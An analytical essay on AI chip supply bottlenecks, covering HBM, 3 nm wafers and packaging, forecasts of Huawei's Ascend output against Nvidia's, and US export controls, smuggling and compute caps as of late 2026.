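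The number of alternative suppliers can matter as much as the size of the stockpile. Germany got through the loss of Russian gas by buying from other suppliers, and ASML's sales to China weakened American export controls for years. Repeated pressure matters because targets recover. Allied bombers attacked the Leuna synthetic fuel plant 22 times, and governments enforcing export controls have to close each new route, such as a shell company or a redesigned chip, faster than the target can find another.

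These lessons come from a biased sample. Historians write about Schweinfurt partly because the result was surprising, and a target that gave in to a threat may leave no episode to study. Governments may also save embargoes for determined rivals, which are the most likely to have prepared. The econometric studies partly avoid this problem because they include every listed company or product in their data. Another approach is to study a case in which a cut-off had the best chance of working. *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* does this with China's 2010 rare-earth embargo on Japan, and finds that market adjustments kept the cost to the target low. A failure in such a case is stronger evidence against cut-offs than one where the controller was weak from the start.

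Lists of failed controls also tend to leave out those that are still working. When the Netherlands blocked sales of EUV machines, China had no stock of them, no second supplier and no quick way to build its own. The harm to China is easy to overlook because SMIC kept its factories running and made 7 nm chips without EUV.

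## How bottlenecks move, and what that does to forecasts

An embargo takes time to hurt its target, and by then a different input may be the binding constraint. SMIC could not make enough logic dies for Huawei in 2024, but by 2026 Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A forecast based only on today's scarce input will therefore be wrong at some point, often by a wide margin.

When one shortage is relieved, another input becomes the limit. In the four-input example, extra HBM raised output from 400,000 chips to 450,000, where packaging ran out. Prices drive the same process over longer periods. Suppliers of a scarce input earn more, so investors fund new capacity for it, while inputs with spare capacity attract little investment. Supply of the scarce input then grows faster than the others until it too has spare capacity.

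How quickly a bottleneck moves depends on the scarce stage's lead time, which is how long a supplier needs to turn a decision to expand into extra output. Suppose a stage meets all demand today, but demand doubles every year while the stage's planned growth is 50 percent a year. It could meet 75 percent of demand after one year and only 42 percent after three. TSMC could add packaging lines in about a year, so the packaging shortage had less time to grow. Logic factories take much longer. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, as Chiam and colleagues point out. The 3 nm shortage of 2026 therefore goes back to decisions TSMC made in 2023 and 2024.

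### Working out when the constraint moves

Suppose a country has enough memory for 1 million chips a year and enough logic for 2 million. Memory supply grows by 80 percent a year and logic by 20 percent.

| Year | Chips memory allows (millions) | Chips logic allows (millions) | Output (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

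Logic takes over as the binding constraint when the two supplies are equal:

1 × 1.8^t = 2 × 1.2^t
t = ln(2) ÷ ln(1.8 ÷ 1.2) = 1.7 years

At that point the country makes 2.7 million chips a year, and annual growth drops from 80 percent to 20 percent. Extending the early trend to year 3 would give a forecast of 5.8 million chips, which is 69 percent too high.

The crossing date is sensitive to the assumptions. If memory grew by 60 percent a year instead of 80, the crossing would come after 2.4 years, and at 100 percent it would come after 1.4. If logic started at 1.5 million chips instead of 2 million, it would come after one year. Since nobody knows next year's growth rates this precisely, a range of dates reflects that uncertainty better than a single date.

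The example also shows why investment tends to arrive late. If a logic factory takes three years to build, its owner would have to start about 16 months before year 0 to have it ready for the crossing. If the same growth rates held then, the country had enough logic for more than three times as many chips as its memory could supply, and the owner had no reason to build, based on either prices or customer demand.

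### The US-led supply chain, 2023 to 2026

| Period | Tightest inputs | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | Several at once | Widespread shortage of H100s, with little packaging capacity |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Packaging | Four American designers took nearly all CoWoS output |
| Rest of 2025 | Memory, and powered buildings at some sites | The same designers took nearly all HBM by the second half |
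| Early 2026 | 3 nm wafers and memory | AI chips moved to 3 nm together, and HBM sold out |
| Late 2026 | Memory, with 3 nm wafers, packaging and power close behind | Buyers expect HBM prices to more than double in 2027 |

Growth rates in 2025 help explain the order of the bottlenecks. CoWoS packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly HBM sales grew about 1.5-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, from $7.5 billion to $11.2 billion, and that world output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers grew 1.3-fold, from 837,000 a quarter to 1.09 million. The HBM figures are in dollars, so they only roughly track the quantity of memory. The packaging shortage eased first because packaging grew fastest. Logic grew slowest, but designers could still take wafers from phones and PCs, which postponed the problem until AI chips reached 3 nm.

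A bottleneck can also move because buyers disappear. HBM sales fell by about 13 percent in the first quarter of 2025, just after US controls shut out Chinese customers. American designers replaced the lost demand within months, and the shortage that followed was worse than the one before.

### Huawei's gap with Nvidia

For China, the best-documented forecast of a moving constraint is Epoch AI's breakdown of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei. It compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone, leaving out stockpiles, smuggled memory and chips without HBM. On that basis, the gap in 2026 is about 200-fold, compared with about 26-fold when every source of memory is included.

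The gap in total compute is the gap in usable HBM (after yield losses) multiplied by the gap in compute per gigabyte:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

The total gap is the gap in usable HBM multiplied by the gap in compute per gigabyte, so logarithms give the share that each one explains. Usable HBM explains 81 percent of the total gap in 2026 (ln 73 ÷ ln 197) and 52 percent in 2028. If Huawei held the gap in compute per gigabyte at 2.7-fold, its total gap in 2028 would be about 30-fold. Nvidia's improving chips cancel most of what China gains from making more memory.

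Epoch AI assumes that HBM limits the number of chips Huawei can make in both years, so memory still binds in 2028 and another stack would still allow more chips. Compute per gigabyte is part of the recipe, not an input that can run out. The breakdown shows what Huawei would have to change to catch up with Nvidia. Determining whether logic dies run out before memory would require a separate forecast of logic dies.

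The ninefold figure is one of the least certain in the breakdown, and it depends partly on Nvidia's own memory shortage. Early reports listed Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, the main chip in its 2028 output, with 1 terabyte of memory. Later ones mentioned versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes 256. If the chip's processing power stayed the same, 192 gigabytes would raise the gap in compute per gigabyte to about twelvefold, and 1 terabyte would cut it to little more than twofold.

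Epoch AI also considered a case much more favourable to China in 2030, in which Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e, still at most 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, because it relies on guesses about a chip with no published specifications.

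### How analysts build a supply forecast

Most forecasts of this kind use the same calculation for each input:

chips an input allows = capacity × yield × allocation ÷ amount per chip

Allocation is the share of the input that goes to the chipmaker. Each input is produced some months before the chip is finished, so the forecaster uses capacity from that earlier date. The forecast is the smallest result across the inputs.

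Lags and ramps make a large difference to forecasts when a stage is growing quickly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will be starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 at the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become a finished AI chip, so chips finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT's output rises steadily, that is about 86,000 to 111,000 wafers, depending on how many it started in late 2025. Multiplying the December 2026 rate by 12 would give 360,000. Epoch AI says that allowing for the ramp and the lag cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

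For 2027 the same method gives about 385,000 wafers, while multiplying the December rate by 12 gives 660,000. If CXMT ran six months behind this schedule, a realistic risk given its late start with HBM3E, the wafers available for 2027 chips would fall by about 39 percent.

Assumptions about yield and allocation can change a forecast as much as capacity does. SemiAnalysis calculated that China's stockpiled HBM was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about Huawei's share and packaging yield, the same stockpile was enough for about 1 million.

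Few of these numbers are public, so analysts infer many of them from company accounts. To estimate TSMC's output of 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI divided $8.01 billion of revenue by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer and got 400,000. SemiAnalysis's figure was 385,000. But Epoch AI thinks the price could be anywhere from $17,000 to $22,000, and that range alone allows for 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. To estimate total HBM sales, Epoch AI divides one supplier's sales by that supplier's estimated market share.

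Unsold stock is another source of error. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China. Those chips had used wafers, memory and packaging but did not appear in sales. Epoch AI has to estimate their number from inventories that Nvidia reports in dollars.

### Why the average forecast is too high

Suppose a country has two inputs, and each will be enough for either 80 or 120 chips, with equal chance and independently of the other. Each input allows 100 chips on average, so a forecaster who used the averages would predict 100. But the country can make 120 chips only if both inputs turn out well:

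| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 80 | 120 | 80 |
| 120 | 80 | 80 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 |

Output averages 360 ÷ 4, or 90, but three times out of four it is only 80. The average falls to 85 with three such inputs and to 82.5 with four.

The error is largest when the inputs are nearly tied. If one input allowed 80 or 120 chips and the other always allowed at least 150, the second would never be the limit, and average output would be 100. Near-ties are probably common in chipmaking, so the error is likely to affect many real forecasts. It disappears if the inputs always rise and fall together, as they might if the same equipment shortage limited both.

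Storage helps with short-term swings in supply. If supplies of the two inputs varied from month to month, a factory could keep spare dies until more memory arrived, and over several years its output would average almost 100 a month. But storage cannot make up for a permanent shortfall, so the correction matters most when forecasters are unsure how large a supply will be over the whole period, as they are with CXMT's yields.

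The usual remedy is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from its plausible range, takes the smallest output that any input allows, and repeats this thousands of times. The results give an average and a range for output, and show how often each input was the binding constraint. It is more useful to forecast that HBM binds in 70 percent of runs and logic in 30 percent than to forecast only that HBM binds.

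### The 200,000-chip estimate

Forecasts of Huawei's output are a good test of these methods because several analysts published figures for the same years. But Huawei does not publish its production, so we can only check the forecasts against other estimates. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. It relied heavily on SemiAnalysis, which had projected 805,000 chips, so their agreement is weak evidence. The market research firm IDC provides a better check, having counted about 812,000 Huawei chips among the accelerator cards shipped in China that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

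The US government's forecast was much lower. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips that year would be at most 200,000, according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports the figure as the number of chips Huawei would be able to make. If Kessler meant all Ascend chips, the forecast was too low by a factor of four.

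Epoch AI suggests that Kessler's figure of 200,000 might cover only chips from China's own supply chain. If that meant both logic and memory made in China, the figure would be too high, because CXMT had shipped little HBM by September 2025. It makes more sense as an estimate of chips with SMIC logic dies and foreign memory. SemiAnalysis thought it was far too low even for that, since it expected SMIC to make enough dies for more than a million chips.

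However it is interpreted, the figure was a poor guide to how many chips Huawei would have, because it left out the stockpile of TSMC dies. Those dies were probably enough for Huawei's entire 2025 output without any from SMIC.

Other forecasters did better at the time. A month before the hearing, an analyst at Mizuho Securities had predicted shipments of 700,000 Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The report attributed the 910C to SMIC and put its yield at about 30 percent, but a teardown found TSMC dies inside the chip. Mizuho was nearly right about the total but may have been wrong about where the chips came from, which would have mattered for the following year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used 800,000 chips for 2025 in a scenario it called very aggressive, and that figure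 is now the central estimate.

### The predicted collapse of 2026

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis warned that Huawei's output would fall steeply in 2026, even with Chinese HBM. It expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The forecast assumed no smuggling.

Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, five times the earlier figure. Splitting both figures by type of memory shows where they differ.

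| Huawei chips in 2026, by memory | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | 240,000 |
| Stockpiled or earlier smuggled HBM | none | 430,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | none | 80,000 |
| Slower memory, no HBM | none | 750,000 |
| Total | 250,000–300,000 | 1.5 million |

The two agree closely on chips with Chinese HBM. About 60 percent of the difference comes from the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses no HBM. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Yet the same article listed disaggregated serving among the ways Chinese companies had adapted. Running prefill and decode on different chips in this way made a chip with slow memory worth selling. The assumption that Huawei would keep building its chips the same way proved wrong.

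Most of the rest comes from the stockpile, which lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected. By its own figures, the 805,000 chips of 2025 needed about 5.8 million stacks out of 13 million, or 7.3 million if a fifth of packages failed. Other Chinese designers and Huawei's earlier chips had used some of the remainder, but probably not all of it.

SemiAnalysis was closer on chips with HBM than the totals suggest. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei will make about 750,000 such chips in 2026, slightly fewer than in 2025. That estimate may be too high, because Chinese HBM is arriving later than Epoch AI assumed. Excluding the chips that need Chinese HBM lowers it to about 510,000.

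Epoch AI's 1.5 million is not a final result either. It includes the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei planned to ship, and the total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects. IDC's count for 2026 will be a better test.

SemiAnalysis's error also depends on the unit. Its 300,000 910Cs would have provided about 230,000 H100e, so its forecast was too low by a factor of five in chips but less than four in compute. Units also complicate comparisons of newer forecasts. Feith (2026), in Senate testimony, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s this year. At 2.5 H100e per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. Even the top of that range is less than half of Epoch AI's 880,000. Part of the difference may come from number format, since an Ascend 950 is worth about a fifth of a B300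 in 8-bit calculations but about a seventh in 4-bit ones.

### Rules for the next forecast

A forecaster should estimate every input, including those in ample supply, and count stocks separately from new production. For Huawei, that means logic dies from each SMIC process, HBM, slower memory and packaging, plus any remaining stockpiles. Forecasters should publish these estimates along with the total. Mizuho's total for 2025 was nearly right, but only a breakdown would have shown how much of Huawei's output depended on dies the company could no longer buy.

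Forecasters should include substitution in the model from the start. For each scarce input, they should ask what the producer would sell, and at what price, if it could get none of that input. Asking this in 2025 would have led them to the 950PR, or at least to a second scenario for 2026. SemiAnalysis could have given the 300,000 as the number of high-bandwidth chips and left room for others. Some substitutes will fail, so each needs its own probability.

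A forecast should state what it counts as well as the date it runs to. A chip starts running roughly half a year after TSMC finishes its logic wafer. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year, a forecast that counts finished wafers will be about 1.6 times as high as one that counts running chips for the same period. "Production in 2027" could mean either. A forecast that runs past the date when the bottleneck is likely to change also needs two growth rates, one for before the change and one for after.

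Finally, a forecaster should name the signs that would show the constraint has moved, before they appear:

- From memory to 3 nm wafers in the US-led chain: spot prices for HBM fall towards contract prices while designers still cannot get enough chips, and Nvidia goes back to larger memory stacks.
- From chips to electricity: the resale price of chips that have no data centre to go to falls, while rents for chips that are already running keep rising. A shortage of chips would raise both.
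- From HBM to logic dies at Huawei: grey-market HBM gets cheaper, and Huawei stops asking customers to bring their own.

A price rise across a whole industry is weaker evidence of which input is scarce. Two smaller Chinese chipmakers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised their prices in September 2026 by about as much as Huawei and Cambricon, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). A memory shortage could explain this, but a shortage of SMIC wafers would explain it almost as well.

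## Choosing which input to control or to expand

A government that restricts or subsidises an input is relying on a forecast of what will be scarce when the policy takes effect. A ban on renting out chips may take months to have an effect, but a ban on chipmaking machines may take years, and the binding constraint could change in that time.

### Slowing another country's compute

A control on an input with slack, like packaging in the four-input example, doesn't reduce compute supply until the slack is gone. A control on the binding input reduces supply as soon as stocks run out, but it also raises the input's price, which gives the target a strong reason to use less of the input, smuggle it or learn to make it.

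Controlling a second input is insurance in case the first control fails. Suppose a country has enough memory for 1 million chips a year and enough logic for 1.5 million. The supply of each input grows 80 percent a year without controls and 20 percent a year with them. The table shows output after three years, in millions of chips.

| Inputs under control | If the controls work | If the memory control fails |
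|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Memory | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Logic | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Both | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The logic control reduces output only if the memory control fails, and then it cuts output by more than half. If each control has a 50 percent chance of failing, independently of the other, the memory control alone lowers expected output from 5.8 million chips to 3.8 million, and adding the logic control lowers it to 3.0 million. The logic control therefore lowers expected output by less than half as much as the memory control does, though it may cost suppliers just as much in lost sales. Its real effect is probably smaller, because a country that learns to build its own etching machines weakens both controls at once.

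Controls on chipmaking machines have to start early to work as insurance, because if a government waits until logic is the target's binding constraint, the target will already have the machines.

A ban on finished chips limits compute whichever of the chipmaking inputs is scarce, because an imported chip already contains all of them. The chip needs only a powered building, and China has spare power. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would add compute equal to about 70 percent of what Huawei is likely to produce this year.

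An export control does the least harm to the countries imposing it and their allies when the input is scarce everywhere. HBM sales fell by about 13 percent just after the United States shut out Chinese buyers, but today the memory makers could sell that memory to Nvidia. In a glut, South Korea would have much more reason to object to the control.

### Raising a country's own compute

A government that wants more compute should expand whatever will be scarce when the new capacity is ready. In the United States, memory and 3 nm wafers are short now, but a subsidy for a new factory would produce little before 2029. Faster permits for power plants and data centres could help as early as 2027, when the grid may have no capacity to spare, though they would add no compute at sites whose operators are still waiting for chips.

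Scarce inputs also attract private money. SK Hynix's customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines, so a government grant for the same lines might only replace their money. Governments can add more where companies can't act alone, for example by approving transmission lines or giving visas to experienced installers. They could also insure manufacturers against a glut, since fear of one held back investment in 2023 and 2024. A guaranteed minimum price, like the one the Pentagon gave the rare-earth miner MP Materials, would cost the government little if the boom continued and would make it easier to justify building a factory before the shortage arrives.

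### The levers compared

| Lever | Speed | Durability | Enforceability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban finished chips | Months | Until the target's own chips are good enough | Weak, because chips pass through many resellers | Lost chip sales |
| Ban HBM | When stocks run out, more than a year for China | Until Chinese output grows, perhaps 2028 | Only three big makers, but high prices reward smuggling | Small during a shortage |
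| Ban new chipmaking machines | Two years or more | Longest, probably into the 2030s for EUV | Strong, because few companies make them | Allied sales and goodwill |
| Ban parts and servicing | Months | Uncertain, because local engineers learn to do repairs | Good for staff visits, weaker for parts | Allied sales and goodwill |
| Restrict remote access | About three months | As long as the best chips depend on American technology | Depends on data centres checking their customers | Lost cloud business |
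| Speed up permits and grid connections | Months to several years | Lasting | Government decides, but turbines may be late | Little public money |
| Subsidise factories | Two to four years or more | While the factory stays competitive | Needs conditions on the recipient | Large, and may replace private money |
| Visas for experienced staff | Months | While the staff stay | Government decides | Small |
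| Training | Weeks for technicians, a decade or more for the whole workforce | Lasting | Employers may not hire | Moderate |

Some of these controls work only in pairs. A ban on chip exports without limits on remote access leaves Chinese companies free to rent the same chips abroad. Banning HBM exports without controlling memory equipment creates a lucrative market for CXMT and lets it buy the tools to supply that market.

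### The rules in December 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed its chip rules several times this year, but the 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment remain the basis for the rest of its rules.

- Chips sold to China: since January, BIS has considered licences case by case for chips up to about the level of the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the limits at 21,000 for total processing performance (speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation) and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. An American laboratory has to test the chips, and shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what its US customers have received. BIS will normally refuse licences for anything stronger, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips.
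- Chinese companies abroad: guidance from BIS (2026) in May confirmed that the licence requirement applies to companies with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world.
- Remote access: since 19 November, sellers have needed a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million in total processing performance, counted across linked sites. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s.
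- HBM and equipment: the December 2024 rules restrict sales of HBM and reach most foreign chipmaking tools that contain chips made with American technology. They exempt companies from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls of their own, which can still sell China some older DUV machines, according to AI Frontiers.

To protect supply in the United States, the January rule also requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American customers. The foundry condition protects logic wafers, but memory is probably the tighter limit. An H200 holds about half as much HBM as a B300 but provides only 1 H100e, compared with 2.5 for the B300. The memory for 600,000 new H200s could instead go into about 300,000 B300s, which would provide about 750,000 H100e instead of 600,000. The condition on delayed orders should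 cover this diversion of memory. Selling H200s already in stock doesn't raise the same problem, because their memory can't easily be reused in another chip.

The November rule closes the route that allowed Chinese companies to rent large amounts of American compute abroad. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. According to Morrison Foerster, it also gives some chip designers fewer ways to prove to a foundry that their chips are not for data centres. That may make it harder to repeat the Sophgo purchase that got Huawei its TSMC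 dies.

The immediate effect seems large. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The firm thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and keep running finished models abroad.

### Beijing's countermeasures

China's main countermeasure is its control of rare earths. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 briefly extended the US trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the rule on hold from November 2025. In exchange, China agreed to suspend the worldwide rare-earth controls it had announced that October, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Rare earths do not limit AI chip output today, so this case shows that control of an input can give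 a country bargaining power even when that input is not the binding constraint. China's suspension now runs only to 10 January 2027, and its licence requirements from April 2025 remain in force.

Beijing has also limited its own companies' purchases by not approving large-scale imports of the H200. In July it called new American proposals a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

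### The bills in Congress and the allies' objections

Three bills that are not yet law are likely to go into the annual US defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last senator whose approval they needed signed off on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make companies track the location of exported AI chips or monitor their inventories. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Negotiators have replaced its complete ban on repairing restricted machines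 in China with a requirement for American permission.

The MATCH Act would not require officials to identify the binding constraint. The Senate text from the U.S. Congress would have agencies identify chokepoints through an annual review of which equipment and factories to cover. An amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would narrow the review to "key" chokepoints and involve allies. In a chokepoint review, agencies look for tools that few companies make, which suits a control meant to last ten years. To predict the control's effect over the next year, officials would also need to know how many of those tools Chinese factories have already installed and how much of that capacity they use.

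ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the bill's most important effect would be to match Dutch and Japanese controls to American ones, but also stresses that no later president could undo the controls alone. This permanence makes controls more credible to suppliers. It also gives China more reason to build its own machines, because it can no longer hope for the controls to be lifted.

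The allies object to the method more than the aim. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had no leaks. Money is also part of the disagreement. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's revenue this year, and AI Frontiers put Tokyo Electron's dependence on China at 45 percent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes a coordination problem in which no country wants to be the first to leave the Chinese market.

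Consultation also gives the target time to stock up. Washington signalled its HBM controls for about nine months before announcing them in December 2024, and they took effect a month later, which gave Chinese companies time to build their stockpile. The MATCH Act's 150 days could lead to a similar rush for machines and spare parts. AI Frontiers would give less notice, even if that meant losing some allied support. That makes sense for HBM, which buyers can stockpile in bulk, but less sense for lithography machines, because the Netherlands and Japan could undo a sudden American ban by continuing to sell.

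### Smuggling and enforcement

AIAIAI.FYI reports that, according to SemiAnalysis's data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If that figure is the power of whole data centres, it equals about 860,000 H100s, well within Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025. If it is the power of the chips alone, it equals about 2.1 million. Either way, smuggled chips probably roughly match or exceed a year of Huawei's output. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

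The enforcement budget is small compared with the trade it covers. AI Frontiers supported a request for $303 million a year for BIS, 60 percent more than its budget at the time. This implies a budget of about $190 million, enough to buy fewer than 5,000 B300s at $40,000 each. AI Frontiers also wants Congress to pay whistleblowers out of the fines. In November, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that lawmakers were criticising the administration for refusing to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies. Nvidia now plans to require foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to run software that can track its chips for US audits.

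Leaks reduce the effect of a control but do not eliminate it. Smuggled chips cost more and come without normal support from the maker. The price of smuggled HBM has to cover payments to everyone who handles it, which makes the Ascend chips that use it less competitive. Enforcement that stops only some shipments can therefore still help by raising the price of the rest.

### Do the controls slow China enough?

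Supporters of the controls point to the size of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce at most 6 percent as much compute as Nvidia this year, even at the extremes of its confidence intervals. It expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as powerful on paper as Huawei's next year, and Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei's limited access to HBM and EUV lithography, both under export control, explains much of the gap.

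Critics reply that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese companies affected by an earlier American rule raised their research spending by almost half. Controls also leave Chinese buyers with few alternatives to Huawei. At this year's prices, 750,000 Ascend 950PRs would bring in roughly $7 billion to $9 billion, some of which might otherwise have gone to Nvidia. That money can pay for better chips, software and production lines, and a China that no longer needs American chips would be immune to future controls.

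CNAS accepts that the controls have intensified China's drive for self-sufficiency but says the results so far are limited and China still cannot make advanced chips at scale. Beijing had already given the industry top priority for many years, as CEIAS notes, which means much of the spending would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe how far China would have got without the controls. The evidence that they have slowed China in the 2020s is therefore much stronger than any evidence about their effect in the 2030s.

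According to AI Frontiers, part of the reasoning behind selling H200s to China is that Chinese companies with access to American chips will not want inferior Chinese ones, which would weaken China's push to make its own chips. Whether this works depends on what limits Huawei's sales. If the limit is demand, each H200 would replace about 1.3 Ascend 910Cs, and China's total compute would hardly change. If the limit is memory, Huawei sells everything it can make whether or not Nvidia is in the market. The 600,000 H200s would then raise China's new supply for the year from about 870,000 H100e to 1.47 million without reducing Huawei's sales.

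Huawei's recent price rises suggest that supply is the limit. Sales of American chips could still lower Huawei's prices and reduce the profits that pay for new factories, but state funding would make up for some of the loss.

Beijing's reluctance to let the H200 in is further evidence against the sales strategy. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. A government that wants its companies to buy Chinese chips can block American ones itself. Supporters of sales can reply that the companies would buy if Beijing let them. CEIAS reports that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training, largely because of its software, and Reuters found Chinese companies trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before Washington tightened the rules.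 That preference is an advantage for Nvidia, but it will fade if Chinese developers have to learn Huawei's software.

AI Frontiers supports strict controls on HBM whether or not the H200 sales continue, because the controls keep Huawei from matching American chips. It also proposes limiting exports to what China can already make in large quantities. The H200 exceeds that limit because it has twice the compute of an Ascend 950 and comes with HBM, which Chinese chipmakers lack. The case for selling would be stronger once CXMT's output grows and Huawei has to compete for customers, but by then the sales could discourage less of the Chinese industry's development.

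### Agreements that depend on counting compute

An international agreement to limit AI development could cap how much compute each side adds or uses. Inspectors would then need to know how many chips exist, where they are and who uses them. The concentrated supply chain would make this easier, because TSMC makes most advanced logic dies and three companies make nearly all HBM.

Each chip design uses a fixed number of HBM stacks, so the supply of stacks limits how many chips can use them. But the 950PR, which is expected to make up half of Huawei's output this year, probably uses no HBM, so inspectors who counted only stacks would miss it. Counting logic dies would be better because every AI chip needs them. For Chinese chips, inspectors would need access to SMIC, which also makes phone chips on its advanced lines.

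Inspectors would have to count parts as well as finished chips, because a company with a stockpile of dies like Huawei's could resume production within months of leaving an agreement. Chips already in use would be harder to count. The gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100e, enough for more than 1,700 clusters of the size that now requires an American licence.

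Location tracking under the Chip Security Act would help to find exported American chips, but not Huawei's, so controls that push China towards its own chips put more of the world's compute beyond American tracking. Satellite images can partly make up for this, because sites with less efficient chips need more power and are easier to find. A site with 100,000 H100e needs about 260 megawatts if it uses 910Cs and about 140 if it uses B300s. The estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger, which relied on such images, still had a roughly fourfold range.

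A cap limits a country only if the country could otherwise exceed it. A limit of 5 million H100e a year for each country would sharply cut American additions, since Nvidia alone will make about 23 million this year, but would have no effect on Huawei's 870,000. China could easily accept such a limit while limited HBM supply holds down its output. In Epoch AI's most favourable case for China, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, and the same limit would then cut that output by more than half. Better algorithms would also loosen the cap for every country. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, chips under a fixed cap could do nine times as much useful work after two years.
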